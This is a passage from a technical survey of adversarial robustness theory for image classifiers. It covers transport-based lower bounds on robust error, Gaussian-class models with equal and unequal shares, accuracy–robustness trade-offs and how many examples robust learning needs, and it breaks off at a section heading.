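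### Bounds computed on image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the theorem to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in each dataset (cats and horses in CIFAR-10). They computed the four million distances between images of different classes, then used a standard assignment algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the fewest pairs more than 2δ apart. They report similar results for other pairs of classes.

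The main comparison used the Euclidean norm and adversarially trained networks. On unperturbed images, the networks were 99.9% accurate for the two greyscale datasets and 97% accurate for CIFAR-10. Under attack, their error rates exceeded the theoretical minimum, and the gap grew with the radius, most of all on CIFAR-10. The true gap may be wider, because a stronger attack might have found more errors.

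Training no longer converged beyond a Euclidean radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that at these radii much of the perturbed data lies close to the boundary between the classes. Conflicts between images cannot explain the failure on CIFAR-10. Pydi and Jog found that the bound for classes 3 and 5, cats and dogs, was still zero at a radius of 3, twice the radius at which training had failed for cats and horses. A zero bound means that no two images from opposite classes in the sample conflict. A shortage of data is also an unlikely explanation, since Bhagoji and colleagues attacked the same images they had used for the bound, which leaves the networks and the training method as the remaining explanations.

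In the l-infinity norm the bound is much less informative. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it is zero at almost every radius Bhagoji and colleagues tried, and one half at δ = 0.5. At that radius an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of 0.5. The late jump is plausible for handwritten digits because their pixels are mostly black or white, so the l-infinity distance between images of different digits is nearly always close to 1.

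For CIFAR-10, the lower bound on error rises above zero only beyond a radius of about 0.2. Pydi and Jog found that it was still zero for cats against dogs at 40/255, or 0.157. Both radii are at least five times the usual radius of 0.031. The measured class separations already implied a bound of zero at the usual radius. The transport computation also gives the size of the unavoidable error at larger radii.

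### What a sample implies about the distribution

All these figures are exact for the sampled images, but the distribution behind them can have a larger unavoidable error, and usually does. The classifier with the lowest robust error on the distribution has the same error on random samples, on average. The best classifier for each sample does at least as well, so on average the bound computed from a sample cannot exceed the true minimum. A clearly positive bound on a large sample is therefore evidence of unavoidable error in the distribution.

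The bound computed from a sample can be zero even when the least robust error on the distribution is positive. For the earlier cube with 3,072 coordinates, labelled by the first coordinate alone, a sample of 50,000 almost certainly gives a bound of zero at every radius up to 0.25. On the distribution, the theorem gives a least robust error of 2δ, which the true labelling attains. The two results differ because each input just above the dividing plane has a free partner just below it in the distribution, but the sample contains no such partners.

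Pydi and Jog doubt that a perfectly robust classifier exists for the true image distributions at large radii, and they tried to obtain lower bounds above zero by adding noise to the sample. They replaced each image with a Gaussian distribution centred on it, then coupled these distributions in two steps, first matching images from opposite classes and then pairing points within each matched pair of distributions. When the standard deviation of the noise was half the average distance between images from opposite classes, the lower bound on robust error for CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 3 rose from 0 to 0.25.

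The bound applies to error measured on the noisy copies. They present it as a limit on any algorithm that trains on such copies, but a classifier trained on noise can still be used on clean photographs. The noise is also very strong. Two clouds of noisy copies at the average distance overlap so much that the best classifier errs about 16% of the time even without an adversary, so most of the 0.25 comes from the noise.

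### Unequal class shares

With unequal shares, a one-to-one coupling no longer fits, because one class has more probability than the other. Pydi and Jog's 2022 paper solves this by leaving part of the larger class without partners. Let the shares be in the ratio T to 1, with T at least 1. Every bit of probability in the smaller class must find a partner in the larger one, no input of the larger class may take more partners than its own probability covers, and the surplus stays unpaired at no cost. If C′ is the smallest fraction of the smaller class that has to accept a partner more than 2δ away, then

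the least robust error = (1 − C′)/(T + 1)

The proof extends Strassen's theorem to distributions with different total mass. Linear programming duality gives the extension for finite sets, and an approximation argument then gives the continuous case.

If class −1 is three times as likely as class +1 in the six-point example, each class −1 point has probability 1/4 and each class +1 point has probability 1/12. At δ = 0.1, the points 0.1 and 0.5 still have partners and 0.9 does not, so C′ = 1/3. With T = 3, the least error is (2/3)/4 = 1/6, half its value when the classes are equally likely.

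With equal shares, the best classifier could give up either member of a conflicting pair, but now it has to give up the lighter points, 0.1 and 0.5. The threshold at 1.05 gives up two heavy points instead, so its robust error is 1/2, worse than the 1/4 of a classifier that always outputs −1. If a heavy example conflicts with three light ones whose combined probability is no more than its own, the best classifier gives up all three.

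### More than two classes

With more classes, an adversary may be able to move examples of three or more classes to the same point, and a classifier can be right about only one of them there. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, compute the least error from groups instead of pairs. A valid group contains examples with different labels that all lie within δ of some common point, and a single example counts as a group. The program gives each group g a weight w(g) of at least zero so as to

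minimise the sum of all w(g), with the weights of the groups containing each example adding up to that example's probability

The least robust error is 1 minus this minimum. Each group represents probability that the adversary moves to one point, where the classifier can classify only one label's share correctly. Unequal class shares need no separate treatment because each example enters the calculation with its own probability. For the original six points, the groups are the two conflicting pairs and the single points 0.9 and 1.2, each with weight 1/6. The weights sum to 4/6, so the least robust error is again 2/6.

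The number of possible groups grows very quickly. Ten classes of 100 images allow 10²⁰ combinations of one image from each class, but only 450,000 pairs. García Trillos and colleagues therefore limit the group size. This can only lower the computed error, so the result is still a valid lower bound. Suppose three equally likely examples from three classes can all reach one common point. The full program puts them in one group of weight 1/3 and gives a least error of 2/3. With only pairs allowed, it gives each of the three pairs weight 1/6, and the bound falls to 1/2.

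On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 images from each of the ten classes, limiting groups to two examples gave nearly the same bound as allowing three, as long as the bound was below about 0.3. This held in both the Euclidean and l-infinity norms, and suggests that larger groups matter little at moderate radii. Groups are also easier to find in the l-infinity norm, because the balls are boxes with parallel sides and a computer can check coordinate by coordinate whether they share a point. According to García Trillos and colleagues, other researchers independently described the same problem in 2023 as a network of conflicts among two or more examples, and also tried limiting the group size.

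For more than two classes, the program's answer is exact only for classifiers that may output probabilities instead of a single label. In the Euclidean plane, three balls can overlap pairwise without sharing a common point. If their centers are examples of three different classes, a classifier with fixed labels can be robust on at most one of them, so its error is at least 2/3. A classifier that gives each of the two classes probability 1/2 in every overlap is wrong at most half the time on each example, so its error is 1/2. The program also gives 1/2, which is a valid lower bound for classifiers with fixed labels, but none of them can reach it here.

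### Other measures of loss

Training methods usually minimise a loss that varies smoothly with the classifier's output instead of counting errors. For such losses, the 2019 paper by Pydi and Jog gives lower and upper bounds on the lowest achievable robust loss. If the loss is a convex function of the input, the lowest robust loss exceeds the lowest clean loss by at least the perturbation radius δ times the smallest average steepness of the loss among allowed classifiers. For perturbations measured in the l-infinity norm, the steepness is the sum of the absolute slopes in all coordinates. If the loss of the best clean classifier changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gap between the lowest robust and clean losses is at most δL.

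Pydi and Jog acknowledge that these bounds are not particularly tight. If the allowed classifiers include one that ignores its input, the increase guaranteed by the lower bound is zero at every radius, because that classifier's loss has slope zero everywhere.

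## Two Gaussian classes, with equal and unequal shares

The smallest robust error has a short formula for two Gaussian classes, though for most distributions it has to be computed numerically. Let θ = (θ₁, …, θ_d) be a fixed list of numbers. An input of class +1 is θ plus noise, and an input of class −1 is −θ plus noise, where the noise in each coordinate is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The classifier's designer knows θ, so it doesn't have to be learned from examples.

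The noise has no upper limit, so either class can produce any input. The separation between the classes is therefore zero, and no positive radius has a robustness ratio below 1. The important quantity is how much probability the overlap involves, which the formula measures.

### The least robust error for equal shares

Suppose first that the classes are equally likely. An adversary with radius δ in the l-infinity norm can shift every coordinate by up to δ. Shrink each coordinate of θ towards zero by δ, stopping at zero, and call the result v:

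vᵢ = θᵢ − δ if θᵢ > δ
vᵢ = 0 if θᵢ lies between −δ and δ
vᵢ = θᵢ + δ if θᵢ < −δ

Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. Write ‖v‖₂ for the ordinary Euclidean length of v, and Q(t) for the upper tail of the standard normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds t. Then

the least robust error over all classifiers = Q(‖v‖₂)

Bhagoji and colleagues derived this from their transport theorem by pairing each input of one class with a shifted input of the other. The result also follows from two elementary steps.

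The first step is to show that no classifier can have a robust error below Q(‖v‖₂). Let z = θ − v, the part of θ that the shrinking removed. No coordinate of z exceeds δ in size, so the adversary may subtract z from every input of class +1 and add z to every input of class −1. The classes are then Gaussians centred at v and −v, still with unit noise. A classifier's robust error is at least its error under these shifts, which is at least the smallest ordinary error for the two shifted classes. The best ordinary classifier picks the nearer centre. It errs when the noise, measured along the line between the centres, carries an input past the midpoint. The midpoint is ‖v‖₂ away from each centre, so this happens with probability Q(‖v‖₂).

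The second step finds a classifier with exactly this error. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d with a threshold. With threshold zero, the adversary's best move against it is to shift every coordinate by δ in the harmful direction, which changes the sum by δ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or δ‖w‖₁ for short. For an input of class +1, the sum before the attack has mean w·θ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. The robust error is therefore

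Q( (w·θ − δ‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ )

If the weights are v itself, the numerator is the sum of |vᵢ| × (|θᵢ| − δ) over all coordinates with nonzero weight. In each of those, |θᵢ| − δ equals |vᵢ|, so the sum is ‖v‖₂². Dividing by ‖v‖₂ gives ‖v‖₂, so the robust error is Q(‖v‖₂). By the first step, no classifier can have a lower robust error.

A linear classifier is thus optimal among all classifiers, including neural networks of any size. (If δ is at least as large as every |θᵢ|, then v is zero, the formula gives one half, and a constant classifier does as well as any other.) The result depends on both classes being Gaussian with the same noise. Bhagoji and colleagues prove a version that allows noise correlated between coordinates, as long as it's the same in both classes, and any convex set of perturbations symmetric around zero.

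In the first step, the adversary stops shifting a coordinate's two class means once they reach zero, even where δ would allow more. If it pushed them past each other, a classifier designed for this attack could reverse how it uses that coordinate. But pushing further would cause more errors in a classifier that does not adapt.

### One strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones

Let θ have 101 coordinates, the first equal to 2 and the other hundred equal to 0.2. The sign of a single weak input coordinate matches the label only 58% of the time, but the hundred weak coordinates together carry as much information as the strong one, because 100 × 0.2² = 4 = 2².

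At δ = 0, the length of v is √(4 + 4) = 2.83 and the least error is 0.0023. At δ = 0.1, the strong coordinate shrinks to 1.9 and each weak one to 0.1, so the length falls to √(3.61 + 1) = 2.15 and the least error rises to 0.016. At δ = 0.2, the weak coordinates are zero and the strong one is 1.8, so the length is 1.8 and the least error is 0.036.

The best classifier changes with the radius too. At δ = 0 its weights are in the ratio 2 to 0.2, at δ = 0.1 they are in the ratio 1.9 to 0.1, and from δ = 0.2 onwards it gives the weak coordinates zero weight. The formula for linear classifiers gives the robust error of each of these classifiers at the other radii.

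| Classifier | Error at δ = 0 | Error at δ = 0.1 | Error at δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at δ = 0 | 0.0023 | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| Best at δ = 0.1 | 0.0035 | 0.016 | 0.056 |
| Best at δ = 0.2 | 0.0228 | 0.029 | 0.036 |

No classifier has the lowest error at both δ = 0 and δ = 0.2. The one with the lowest clean error has nearly three times the least possible robust error at δ = 0.2. Its weights add up to 22, so the adversary can lower its sum by 22 × 0.2 = 4.4, more than half of the mean of 8. The weak coordinates account for 4.0 of this reduction. The classifier that ignores them is far less vulnerable to the adversary, but its clean error is ten times as high.

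The weak coordinates also make the least error rise quickly at first. The length of v falls by 1.03 between δ = 0 and δ = 0.2, but by only 0.2 over the next 0.2, because by then the adversary can reduce only the strong coordinate. Bhagoji and colleagues observe that, in general, δ erases more coordinates as it grows, and each further increase has less effect.

The conflict between clean and robust error disappears when the adversary's norm matches the shape of the noise. If the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most r, the adversary can lower the sum w·x by r‖w‖₂. That reduces the argument of Q by r for every linear classifier, so their ranking stays the same. The lowest robust error is Q(‖θ‖₂ − r) for r up to ‖θ‖₂, and a single classifier attains it at every radius. With equal shares, then, the conflict arises because the perturbation is measured coordinate by coordinate while the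 noise is equally strong in every direction. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that such a mismatch creates "non-robust features", coordinates that help on unperturbed inputs but that an adversary can erase completely.

### Unequal shares

Now let class +1 be the smaller class, with share π below one half, and let

q = ln( (1 − π)/π )

be the logarithm of the ratio between the shares. At a ratio of 9 to 1, q is 2.20. When the classes are equally common, q is zero.

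The adversary's plan is the same as before and leaves Gaussians centred at v and −v. At a point x, the logarithm of the ratio between their densities is 2v·x. The best ordinary classifier outputs +1 if this exceeds q, that is, if

v·x > q/2

Along the direction of v, the boundary has moved away from the midpoint, towards the smaller class and beyond, by a distance t = q/(2‖v‖₂). The robust error of this classifier is

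Q(‖v‖₂ − t) on the smaller class
Q(‖v‖₂ + t) on the larger class

and the least robust error is the average of the two, weighted by π and 1 − π. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved that this classifier has the lowest robust error among linear classifiers for l-infinity perturbations. They found the general case difficult and proved optimality over all classifiers only when θ has a single nonzero coordinate. The restriction seems unnecessary with two classes. Every classifier errs at least as often as the best ordinary classifier for the shifted Gaussians, and the two steps used for equal shares show that the linear classifier's robust error is exactly that. Dobriban and colleagues use this kind of argument themselves for part of their three-class results, and credit it to earlier work on two classes.

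The shift t grows with δ, because ‖v‖₂ shrinks while q stays the same. An adversary can weaken the evidence in the input but cannot change the class shares, so the best classifier relies more on the shares as δ grows. When v is close to zero, the classifier outputs the larger class nearly everywhere.

The effect on the boundary is easiest to see with a single coordinate. If the larger class is centred below the threshold, the robust error includes that class's inputs down to δ below the threshold and the smaller class's inputs up to δ above it. Raising the threshold slightly therefore removes errors on the larger class near the lower of these points and adds errors on the smaller class near the upper one. At the threshold with the lowest clean error, the densities of the two classes, multiplied by their shares, are equal. Moving from there by δ towards each class's own centre raises both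 densities, but raises the larger class's by a greater factor, because its centre is farther away and a Gaussian density changes proportionally faster far from its centre. Raising the threshold thus removes more errors than it adds, so the threshold with the lowest robust error is higher. With equal shares, the two factors are the same and the same threshold minimises both errors.

Dobriban and colleagues describe the result as an amplified imbalance. For a single coordinate θ, the best robust classifier at radius δ is the best ordinary classifier for data in which q is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − δ/θ). When δ is half of θ, this doubles q, the logarithm of the ratio of the shares, and so squares the ratio. The best robust threshold for a 9 to 1 split is then the same as the best ordinary threshold for an 81 to 1 split.

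### What happens to the smaller class

With the same θ as before and a 9 to 1 split, the best robust classifier at each radius has the following errors.

| Radius δ | Length of v | Shift t | Error on smaller class | Error on larger class | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 0.39 | 0.7% | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 0.61 | 11.7% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 53.9% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
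| 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 95.5% | 0.3% | 9.9% |

At δ = 1, the classifier is wrong on more than half of the smaller class, even though its robust accuracy is 93%. At δ = 1.5, it is wrong on almost all of the smaller class, while its error on the larger class has gone down. It is then nearly the same as a constant classifier, which has an average error of 10%.

The average hides this because an error rate of 54% in a class with a tenth of the examples adds only 5.4 points. The classifier minimises robust error, so the disparity isn't a result of bad training, and a designer who wanted both classes treated alike would have to minimise something else. For example, keeping the boundary at the midpoint gives a robust error of 15.9% in each class at δ = 1. This raises the average from 7.0% to 15.9% and lowers the error on the smaller class by 38 points.

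Yang and colleagues mention the same problem among the limitations of robustness research. Test accuracy combines all classes, so a drop in accuracy can hide errors on a class that makes up a negligible part of the data, especially when people expect robust training to reduce accuracy somewhat. They suggest the stricter goal of maintaining accuracy on every class, along with robustness to attacks that exploit an imbalance in the dataset. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so results on it provide little evidence about this problem.

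### Does the trade-off grow with imbalance?

Dobriban and colleagues say in their abstract that the trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy "grow when data is imbalanced". Their theorem for Euclidean perturbations shows that one classifier minimises both the clean and the robust error when the classes have equal shares, but that no classifier does when the shares are unequal, whatever the size of the network or the amount of data. They also prove that, for any classifier, some threshold on θ·x does at least as well on both errors, so varying the threshold gives every trade-off worth considering.

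They illustrate this with shares of 0.2 and 0.8, a θ of length 1 and a Euclidean radius of 0.5. The problem reduces to one coordinate, where the Euclidean and l-infinity norms agree. Clean error is lowest at a threshold of 0.69, and robust error is lowest at 1.39.

| Threshold | Clean error | Robust error at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Constant −1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

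The classifier with the lowest clean error does worse under attack than one that ignores its input.

As the classes become more imbalanced, the distance between the two thresholds grows without limit, because it is proportional to q, but the difference in robust error does not. In this example, the robust error of the classifier with the lowest clean error equals the minimum at equal shares, exceeds it by 2.2 percentage points at 4 to 1, and exceeds it by only 0.2 points at 99 to 1. When one class is very rare, both classifiers output the other class almost everywhere, so their errors are nearly the same. The abstract's claim is best read as meaning that imbalance creates a conflict where equal classes have none. This doesn't always hold for l-infinity perturbations, because a θ with strong and weak coordinates produces a conflict even at equal shares.

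With a third class, the best robust classifier may never output one of the classes. Suppose three classes on a line are centred at −1, 0 and +1 with unit noise, and have shares of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The classifier with the lowest clean error assigns the middle class to inputs within 0.35 of zero. Its clean error is 39.8%, and its robust error at δ = 0.3 is 54.2%. A classifier that never outputs the middle class and splits the line at zero has a higher clean error, 41.1%, but a lower robust error, 46.9%.

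If the middle class's region is narrower than 2δ, it contains no whole ball of radius δ, so no input from that class is classified robustly, and the neighbouring classes' regions shrink. The best classifier therefore gives the middle class either no region or one wider than 2δ. Dobriban and colleagues show that a tiny change in the shares can make the optimal thresholds jump from one case to the other, which never happens with two classes or without an adversary. They prove this for classifiers that give the middle class a single interval (or, in more dimensions, a slab). They also prove that ignoring the middle class is optimal among all classifiers if it is rare enough, and they conjecture that interval classifiers are optimal in the remaining cases.

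### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, turned the contrast between strong and weak coordinates into a theorem about every accurate classifier. Their two classes are equally likely, and an input has d + 1 coordinates, or features:

- x₁ equals the label y with probability p, and −y otherwise. They use p = 0.95 as their example.
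- x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent Gaussians with mean ηy and unit noise, where η is small.

The first feature is reliable but imperfect. It takes only the values +1 and −1, so an adversary with a radius below 1 cannot change its sign. Each of the other features is only weakly correlated with the label, but the sign of their average is nearly always right if there are enough of them. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign gives the wrong label only 0.13% of the time.

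A radius of 2η, here 0.06, reverses this. The adversary shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label, so that a mean of η becomes a mean of −η. The classifier that uses the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The theorem extends the conclusion to all classifiers:

if the clean error is at most a, the robust accuracy at any radius δ ≥ 2η is at most a × p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy goes to zero as clean error goes to zero.

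The factor p/(1 − p) comes from comparing attacked inputs with ordinary ones. If the adversary shifts the weak features of a class +1 input whose first feature is correct, the result has the same distribution as an unperturbed class −1 input whose first feature is wrong. A classifier that outputs +1 on such points is right about the attacked inputs and wrong about the ordinary ones. The attacked inputs make up a fraction p of their class, and the ordinary inputs they imitate make up a fraction 1 − p of theirs, so each point of robust accuracy gained this way adds (1 − p)/p points of clean error. When the attacked input's first feature is wrong, each point gained adds more clean error than this, so robust accuracy over all inputs is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

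The theorem rules out a classifier that comes close to the lowest clean error, which is far below 5%, and stays robust. More data cannot help, since the argument assumes complete knowledge of the distribution. The theorem is not a lower bound on the robust error of every classifier. A classifier that uses only x₁ has a clean and a robust error of 5% at any radius below 1, and Tsipras and colleagues point out that it meets their bound exactly. No classifier has a robust error below 5% once δ reaches η, because the adversary can then erase the weak features, as in the Gaussian formula.

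The earlier example with θ = (2, 0.2, …, 0.2) behaves similarly. At δ = 0.4, twice the mean of the weak coordinates, the classifier with the lowest clean error has a robust error of 0.61, which is worse than guessing. The lowest possible robust error is 0.055.

Tsipras and colleagues also analyse training in their model, using a support vector machine, a standard method for fitting a linear classifier, with p at most 0.975 and η at least 4/√d. Ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at radii of 2η and above. Training on the worst-case perturbations gives clean and robust accuracy of p. On MNIST, they found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust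 classifier, and adding the weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. These results match their model's predictions, but they cover only linear classifiers on an easy dataset.

### The reply about separation

Yang and colleagues object that this distribution is not separated. The first feature sometimes disagrees with the label and the Gaussian features can take any value, so inputs of opposite classes can lie arbitrarily close together. For separated classes, the nearest-class rule has zero clean error and zero robust error at radii below half the separation, so the two goals no longer conflict. They add that the theorem needs a radius of at least 2η, whereas the usual radii are far smaller than the distances they measured between images. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

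The first part of the objection is correct. The theorem's limit depends on the 5% of inputs for which x₁, the reliable feature, is wrong. If x₁ were never wrong, opposite classes would always differ by 2 in that coordinate, and a classifier using x₁ alone would be perfect at every radius below 1. The limit would then be infinite and rule out nothing.

The second part is weaker because it assumes that η is comparable to the distance between images. In the model, η is half the distance between the class averages in one weak feature. The distance between two individual inputs is much larger and comes mostly from noise. With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest two inputs from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart in the l-infinity norm. At δ = 0.06, the sample's robustness ratio would be below 0.03, lower than that of any image dataset Yang and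 colleagues measured. By their test, this distribution would be very well separated at a radius where the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues fully applies.

So the measured distances can't settle whether real images resemble the model. The matching between conflicting inputs suggests a better question, which is what share of inputs one would have to discard to leave the two classes more than 2δ apart. In the model this share is 5% for δ from η to 1, because that is the least robust error throughout the range. Yang and colleagues had to remove only a handful of images from their datasets, but, as with the high-dimensional cube, a sample would not reveal the other conflicts even if they existed.

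Tsipras and colleagues do not claim to have shown that images are like this either. In the abstract on the ICLR conference website, they write that an inherent tension "exists", but in another version they write that it "may exist". They accept that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for standard datasets. Human vision is the usual example, but they note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Even where a perfect classifier exists, they argue, current networks may get part of their accuracy from such features and lose it when robust training removes them.

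## How many examples robust learning needs

The designer of the Gaussian classifiers above knew the centre θ. A learner who has to estimate θ from a small sample can fail even if an almost perfect robust classifier exists.

### Two Gaussian classes with an unknown centre

Schmidt and colleagues study the same two equally likely classes, but with noise of standard deviation σ instead of 1 in each coordinate. The Euclidean length of θ is about √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1. σ can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4), which exceeds 1 in high dimensions. A single coordinate is then weak evidence of the class, but all d together identify it almost perfectly.

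Someone who knows θ can also classify robustly. If every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, the earlier formula gives Q((1 − δ)√d/σ) as the smallest possible robust error. With d = 10,000, σ = 5 and δ = 0.25, this is Q(15), which is practically zero.

For low clean error, one labelled example (x, y) is enough. Schmidt and colleagues use the list y·x as the weights of a linear classifier and prove that its clean error is at most 1% with high probability. For robust error they prove an upper and a lower bound on the number of examples n, in which c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive constants:

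- If σ is at most c₁d^(1/4) and n is at least c₂δ²√d, the average of y·x over the sample gives weights with a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability. This covers radii from d^(−1/4)/4 to 1/4. At smaller radii one example is enough.
- If σ equals a constant times d^(1/4) and n is at most c₃δ²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. The expectation is also over the centre, whose coordinates are independent standard normal draws.

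At a fixed radius, the number of examples needed for robust learning therefore grows like √d, up to a logarithmic factor, while clean learning needs one example.

The lower bound applies to an algorithm's error averaged over random centres, so every algorithm has at least that much error for some centre. An algorithm that starts with the right information about θ could still succeed with less data. For this reason, Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building more prior knowledge into networks might help on real images.

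### What the sample leaves uncertain

The proof of the lower bound asks what a learner can know about θ after n examples. Let z be the average of y·x over the sample. Before seeing any data, the learner knows only that each coordinate of θ is a standard normal draw. By Bayes' rule, the best guess afterwards is

m = n/(n + σ²) × z

and each coordinate of θ still has variance σ²/(n + σ²) around this guess. When n is much smaller than σ², the guess is close to zero in most coordinates, even though the true coordinates have size 1.

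Given the sample, a new input of class +1 follows a Gaussian centred at m, and one of class −1 follows a Gaussian with the same variance centred at −m. If no coordinate of m exceeds δ in absolute value, an adversary can subtract m from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution given the sample, so any classifier built from the sample has an expected error of one half.

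The adversary only has to erase m, the learner's estimate of θ. The true θ may be far too large to erase. Over repeated samples, a coordinate of m has a typical size of √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d such coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. The argument therefore works while n is below roughly δ²σ²/(2 log d). Since σ² is of order √d, this is the bound in the theorem.

Clean learning needs fewer examples because it can add up many poor guesses. With d = 10,000 and σ = 5, each coordinate of y·x has the same sign as the matching coordinate of θ only 56% of the time, but the weighted sum over all 10,000 coordinates is almost always right. An l-infinity adversary can erase weak features like these. They are weak here because the learner has seen so little data, whereas those in the earlier examples were weak in the distribution itself.

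The attack shifts all inputs of a class by the same amount, whatever classifier the learner chose. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the bound therefore also applies when there is no adversary but the class centres move by up to δ per coordinate between training and use.

### The exact loss after n examples

In their proof, Schmidt and colleagues count only samples in which the adversary can erase m completely. A sample adds nothing to the bound if even one coordinate of m exceeds δ, although one remaining coordinate hardly helps the learner. Bhagoji and colleagues remove this weakness by applying their transport theorem to what the learner knows.

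After n examples, the learner faces two Gaussians with known centres m and −m, and the solution to that problem is the soft-thresholding rule for a known centre. The best learning algorithm shrinks each coordinate of m towards zero by δ and uses the result, v̂, as its weights. Its expected robust error is the average over samples of

Q( ‖v̂‖₂ / s )

where s is the standard deviation of a new input around m, slightly above σ. No learning algorithm has a lower expected error in this setting. (In their proof, Bhagoji and colleagues leave out the uncertainty about θ that remains after the sample, which amounts to using σ for s. The difference is negligible in high dimensions.)

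For d = 10,000, σ = 5 and δ = 0.5, the formula gives the following errors. The last column is for a learner that uses the plain average z as its weights, as in the upper bound of Schmidt and colleagues.

| Examples | Least clean error | Least robust error | Robust error with plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | 43% | 100% |
| 2 | below 0.001% | 23% | 99% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 3% | 71% |
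| 9 | below 0.001% | 0.002% | 1% |

After one example, about 108 of the 10,000 coordinates of m exceed 0.5. The chance that none does is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰, so the earlier lower bound is practically zero. The true minimum robust error is still 43%, because those 108 coordinates carry too little information to classify well.

Nine examples are plenty in this case, because √d is only 100 and the constants are modest. The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with the dimension, and does not by itself explain why tens of thousands of images are too few for CIFAR-10.

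Bhagoji and colleagues say that their exact loss closes the logarithmic gap between the two bounds, but they do not say which bound has the right order. At a fixed radius, their formula agrees with the lower bound, δ²√d/log d. The share of coordinates that survive the shrinking falls roughly like e^(−t²/2), where t is δ divided by the typical size of a coordinate of m. The surviving coordinates carry enough information once t² has fallen to about log d, which happens when n is of order δ²σ²/log d. The plain average needs more data, by a factor of about log d, because it keeps the small, unreliable weights, all of which an adversary can exploit.

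### Data with only two values per coordinate

In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, robust learning does not need the extra examples it needs in the first. Every input coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for a clean error of 1%.

Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, of order √d when τ and the radius are both of order d^(−1/4). But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes every perturbation smaller than 1. Its robust error then equals its clean error, so one example suffices for robustness too. Rounding works because such a perturbation cannot turn one possible input into another, as any perturbation can in the Gaussian model.

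On MNIST, where most pixels are black or white, a fixed rounding layer at the start of the network greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many values. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images counting the extra set, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. These experiments fit the theory, but they measure how many examples particular networks need with one training method, and a better method might need fewer.

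### A fixed centre and a large sample

A random centre makes the calculation tractable, but a learner usually faces one fixed θ and has no prior distribution for it. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) study this case in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, for any noise covariance and any convex set of perturbations symmetric around zero. They measure the excess robust error, which is the learner's robust error minus the lowest possible robust error.

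Their measure of difficulty is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r. With unit noise and l-infinity perturbations, r is 2‖v‖₂, where v is θ after the shrinking by δ, so the least robust error is Q(r/2). They prove that a practical algorithm has an excess error of order

r × e^(−r²/8) × d/n

and that no algorithm can do essentially better on all Gaussian problems with the same r. The lower bound follows from the shift used for a known centre, which makes learning robustly around θ at least as hard as learning without an adversary around v.

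The factor d/n also appears in ordinary classification, with 2‖θ‖₂ in place of r. Robust learning needs more examples because its exponential factor is about e^((‖θ‖₂² − ‖v‖₂²)/2) times as large. The printed comparison has the sign reversed, but its conclusion is right. For the earlier θ with one coordinate of 2 and a hundred of 0.2, the squared length falls from 8 to 3.24 at δ = 0.2. The ratio is then about 11, so a learner would need roughly eleven times as many examples for the same excess error.

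Dan and colleagues also show that the plain average can fail however much data there is. With more examples it approaches θ, which gives the best classifier when there is no adversary. In the same case as before, the robust error of that classifier is almost three times the minimum. Their algorithm estimates the centre and the covariance, then shrinks the centre before computing the weights. In a simulation with 50 coordinates and up to 12,800 examples, the algorithm's excess error kept falling, while the plain average's levelled off.

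These rates describe how the remaining error shrinks in large samples. The algorithm has to invert an estimated covariance matrix, which takes more examples than there are coordinates. The rates do not replace the √d bound of Schmidt and colleagues, which concerns samples far smaller than d, where a learner may do no better than a constant classifier.

Both results concern the number of labelled examples. According to Dan and colleagues, three groups showed in 2019 that a learner given additional unlabelled inputs can reach high robust accuracy with as few labels as clean learning needs.

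### Classes that a hyperplane separates

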